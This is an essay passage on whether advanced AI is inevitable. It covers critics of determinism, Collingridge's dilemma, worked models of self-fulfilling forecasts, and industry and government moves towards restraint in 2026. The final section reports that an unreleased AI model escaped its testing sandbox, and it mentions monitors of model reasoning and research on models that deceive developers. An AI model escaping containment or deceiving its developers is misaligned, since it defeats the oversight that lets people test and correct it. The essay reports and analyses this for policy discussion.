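Barnett and colleagues also support the stronger claim by arguing that if one company holds back, a rival will take its place. This is usually true of one engineer and often true of one company, but it does not extend to everyone at once. Suppose a project needs 100 specialists, and 1,000 people in the world could do the work. Any 900 of them can refuse without affecting the project, so each person could truthfully say that refusing alone would make no difference. But if 901 refuse, the project stops, at least until somebody trains replacements.

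### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the fullest reply to the Mechanize essay. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago thinks Barnett and colleagues hold a secular version, in which nobody controls technology and so nobody is to blame for building it. He co-founded a company that makes AI for individual users, so he has a business interest in the opposite conclusion.

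Drago points out that Calvin preached to make converts and that Marx wrote a pamphlet to stir up a revolution he considered certain. He argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. This is the idle argument again, and Chrysippus's reply applies here too, since the revolution might be inevitable partly because people write pamphlets.

Drago's point about recruitment is better. Few people can advance the best AI systems, and he mentions a report that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars. A company that needs such people benefits if they believe that refusing to work on these systems is futile. The fewer spare specialists there are, the fewer refusals it takes to stop a project.

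He also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, mainly using the example of renewable energy. Solar panels have become roughly 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever made, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90 per cent. Governments in Germany and elsewhere paid for early doublings when solar power could not compete with coal, and it is now often the cheapest new source of electricity. Solar power might have become cheap eventually without this support, as a determinist could reply, but the carbon dioxide from coal burned in the meantime would have stayed in the atmosphere.

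Drago hopes that early investment could do the same for AI that assists workers, making it good enough to compete with AI that replaces them. But automation has a learning curve too. Drago expected assistants to improve faster because they have more customers. He was writing in 2025, when AI agents were clumsy and assistants were more useful. Agents have become much better since then, so assistants have lost much of their lead. Drago admits he cannot guarantee success.

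Ilija Lichkovski objects that influence over history is very uneven, so a few people at a few moments can matter far more than everyone else. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Lichkovski argues that many such moments, added together, make histories diverge.

Petrov's decision may have prevented a nuclear war, but it had no effect on whether nuclear weapons existed. It therefore supports the claim that individuals can affect how people use a technology, which could be true even if what people invent is largely determined. Small differences also may not grow into large ones. They do in the weather, but a thermostat cancels them, and Dafoe's theory implies that competition cancels many of them in history. Lichkovski would need to show that small differences in how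 technology develops tend to grow, as they do in the weather.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, accepts that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but thinks it could become one, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. On this view, past failures of restraint are evidence about the institutions of the time. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless.

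A little evidence suggests that such tools could work. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about an experiment at Google DeepMind in which an AI system read people's opinions on a political question and drafted a statement the group could endorse, and did so better than hired human mediators. But the participants had no military or commercial interests at stake. Kulveit shows that better coordination is possible, which refutes strict inevitability, but gives little reason to expect it in time.

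Dafoe disagrees with the critics. He does not want to give people who are trying to shape history "a naive model of what's possible". He thinks history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts, because a system can resist change. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War. People who know where a system resists change can direct their efforts to where the effects will last.

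Dafoe argues that to improve the order in which technologies arrive, a person usually has to find two workable paths and predict which will turn out better. Finding them is hard because anyone who knew the next workable technology could make a fortune from it, so other people are already looking. Even success may achieve less than it seems to. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But companies needed something like it to sell useful assistants, so Dafoe thinks the researchers may have brought it forward by only a couple of years. He still considers safety research a very good bet, but would direct it at problems the market will not solve in time, such as models that deceive their developers.

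### Collingridge's dilemma

Dafoe's second task, predicting which path will turn out better, is half of the dilemma that Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do.

CFCs fit this closely. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed these chemicals as refrigerants in 1928, to replace gases that could poison people when they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and nobody had reason to suspect they were harmful. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By then manufacturers were putting them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world, and governments didn't sign a treaty limiting them until 1987.

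Early action can still be worthwhile despite the dilemma. If it costs £5 million to change a design now, and £40 million to change it later if it proves harmful, acting now is cheaper on average when the chance of harm is above 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. A forecaster who can tell a 5 per cent chance from a 20 per cent chance is therefore useful, even without certainty. If later change is impossible and the harm would cost £1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent.

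But this holds only if somebody knows which change to make. If engineers can imagine twenty harms, each with its own £5 million remedy, preventing all of them costs £100 million. And in 1928, engineers would not have imagined the harm that mattered.

Collingridge therefore advised people to rely less on predicting harm and more on keeping decisions easy to correct. He favored technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix, even if another option seems better in theory. For example, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies other people have made.

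His advice works only if people have time to notice a fault and respond. In Vinge's hard takeoff, a technology might go within days from too new to understand to too powerful to change. People could then make only the corrections they had decided on beforehand.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction can influence the event it predicts, which Popper called the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle tells King Laius that his son will kill him. Laius has the baby abandoned, so Oedipus grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel on the road. In 1948, Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it will fail and all withdraw their money.

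In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast about society can be correct even if the public reacts to it. Herbert Simon, their colleague in Pittsburgh, proved the same thing for elections that year. Some people had concluded that correct public forecasts were impossible because the public's reaction would always spoil them.

Let *p* be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and *f(p)* the share the candidate actually gets after voters have seen the forecast. Both lie between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if *f(p)* = *p*. If *f* is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, at least one such forecast must exist. The gap *f(p)* − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0, because no share is below 0, and it cannot be positive at *p* = 1, because no share is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous,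 it must equal zero for some *p* between 0 and 1, inclusive.

Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that

*f(p)* = 0.7 − 0.2*p*.

A pollster who publishes 70 per cent will be wrong, because the candidate will get 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 56 per cent. A forecast *p* comes true if 0.7 − 0.2*p* = *p*, which makes *p* about 0.583. If the pollster publishes 58.3 per cent, just enough supporters stay at home to make the forecast right. The theorem only guarantees that a correct forecast exists, and to find it the pollster has to know how voters react.

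In that example only one forecast can come true. There may be several if people tend to do what they expect others to do. Imagine a thousand firms deciding whether to automate, each keener to do so the more of its rivals it expects to automate. Let *p* be the share that a trusted forecaster says will automate, and let the share that then does so be

*f(p)* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true.

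| Published forecast | Share of firms that then automate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

The middle forecast is unstable. If the forecaster first publishes 60 per cent and then keeps updating the forecast to match each result, it rises to 64.8, 71.6 and 80.3 per cent and continues towards 100. If the first forecast is 40 per cent, the updates fall towards zero.

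A correct forecast cannot by itself show that the outcome was inevitable. Suppose firms do whatever a forecaster announces they will do. A forecast that every firm will automate will then be exactly right, even though automation was not inevitable, because a forecast that no firm would automate would also have come true. The record would look the same if every firm had been going to automate regardless of the forecast.

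A forecast's effect on the outcome depends on how many firms respond to it. If only a tenth do, and 80 per cent of the others automate regardless, the share of all firms that automate is 0.72 + 0.1(3*p*² − 2*p*³). This share lies between 72 and 82 per cent whatever the forecaster publishes, and only one forecast, about 81 per cent, comes true. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that AI is like this, because companies respond mostly to profits and to what they see their rivals doing.

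The guarantee fails if *f* jumps. Suppose a government will restrict a product if the published forecast is that at least half of households will buy it. With restrictions, 20 per cent of households buy it, and without them 80 per cent do. Any forecast below 50 per cent therefore leads to a result of 80 per cent, and any forecast of 50 per cent or more leads to 20 per cent, so no single published figure can be right. The forecaster can still be useful by publishing both figures and stating the condition for each. Many warnings about dangerous technology are best stated this way, since the people who issue them hope that somebody will act to prevent what they predict.

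### Whether talk of inevitability changes behaviour

The evidence that talk of inevitability changes what people do about technology is thin, and most of it consists of arguments and single cases.

The social scientist Taylor Dotson argues that determinism discourages people from trying to steer technology. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015), he takes an example from Shane Hamilton, a historian of American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, people who favoured large industrial farms popularised the word "agribusiness", which made such farms sound like the next stage of technical progress. Dotson thinks this helped move farm policy towards subsidies for corporations. But large farms also had cheaper machinery and more lobbyists, and the example doesn't show what policy would have been without the word.

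Shared expectations can also help people achieve things. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) criticises determinist talk about AI for closing off careful thought about what might happen. It also describes a study of NASA by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who found that planetary scientists project their current work far into the future as if the later missions were settled. This helps teams work together despite uncertain budgets. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, also helped companies coordinate. From the 1990s the chip industry published shared road maps based on it, and suppliers designed their equipment to be ready on the expected dates.

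The closest experiments are about elections and disease rather than technology. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported in 2020 that seeing a candidate's chances of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jesper Akesson and colleagues found that people who came to believe the virus was more infectious became less willing to take precautions, presumably because they expected to catch it anyway. Both results fit Dotson's argument. But an engineer choosing an employer or a minister drafting a law has more at stake than a single voter, and may pay less attention to a forecast. Someone who thinks a technology is inevitable might also work harder to make it safe.

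### Moves towards restraint in 2026

In the second half of 2026, people able to hold AI back began to discuss doing so. In August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it did this after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra; a pause in training does not stop a company from releasing models it has already trained.

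By November, people were arguing about whether to build such models at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

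In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wants developers across the industry to agree on limits based on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and other measurements. They would not exceed these limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for instance with a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but says he does not know what they will be. His proposal is a possible answer to Collingridge because it sets the stopping point before anybody knows the effects.

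Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the companies' loss figures are not comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more fragments. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first company's software divides the passage into 1,200 fragments and the second's into 1,800, their losses per fragment are 0.75 and 0.5. A limit of 0.7 per fragment would stop the second company but not the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would make the figures comparable. A limit on loss alone would also miss the abilities that models gain in later training.

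Governments were also acting, though less consistently. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House in September, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs. Even so, the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), and the leaders agreed to open an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

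Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further, calling on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control over AI systems. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposes to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

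| Move | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in frontier training | A decision about its own training, which OpenAI can reverse |
| Altman's idea of a joint pause | Nothing |
| OpenAI's new safety requirements | Rules for its own releases, which "could" slow them |
| Anthropic's statement to Axios | Nothing definite, since "may" names no condition |
| Pachocki's common limits | Nothing unless other developers agree |
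| US–Chinese safety channel | Setting up a way to talk |
| US–Chinese understanding on military AI | A principle, by Bessent's account, with no published method |
| Burnham's call for human control | Britain to seek an agreement and set up a cabinet committee, but nobody to limit AI |

Being involved in a decision also requires much less than controlling it. An officer who has to approve 500 recommendations from an AI system in a twelve-hour shift has about 86 seconds for each. The officer is involved, but may be doing little more than agreeing. Competition would push countries toward such quick approvals, because a country whose officers took an hour over each decision could lose to one whose officers took a minute.

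These moves affect the timing, order and control of superhuman AI more than whether it ever comes. A pause would delay it. Pachocki's limits would change the order of development if they required better monitoring before more capable models. Keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which some of Mills's sources favour, would reduce the public's risk from misuse but give a few companies control of abilities that nobody else had. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and a company can still use an internal model to build the next one.

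Companies deciding whether to hold back may be in much the same position as the thousand firms, each more willing to stop if it expects the others to stop. If so, either a shared limit or a race could sustain itself, depending on what each company expects the others to do. But a company that secretly broke the limit might gain a great deal, so rivals would need some way to check that the others were keeping to it.

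Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this as a delay. It would count against their view only if rivals gave up such models for good, and in late November 2026 the companies were still debating whether to do that.
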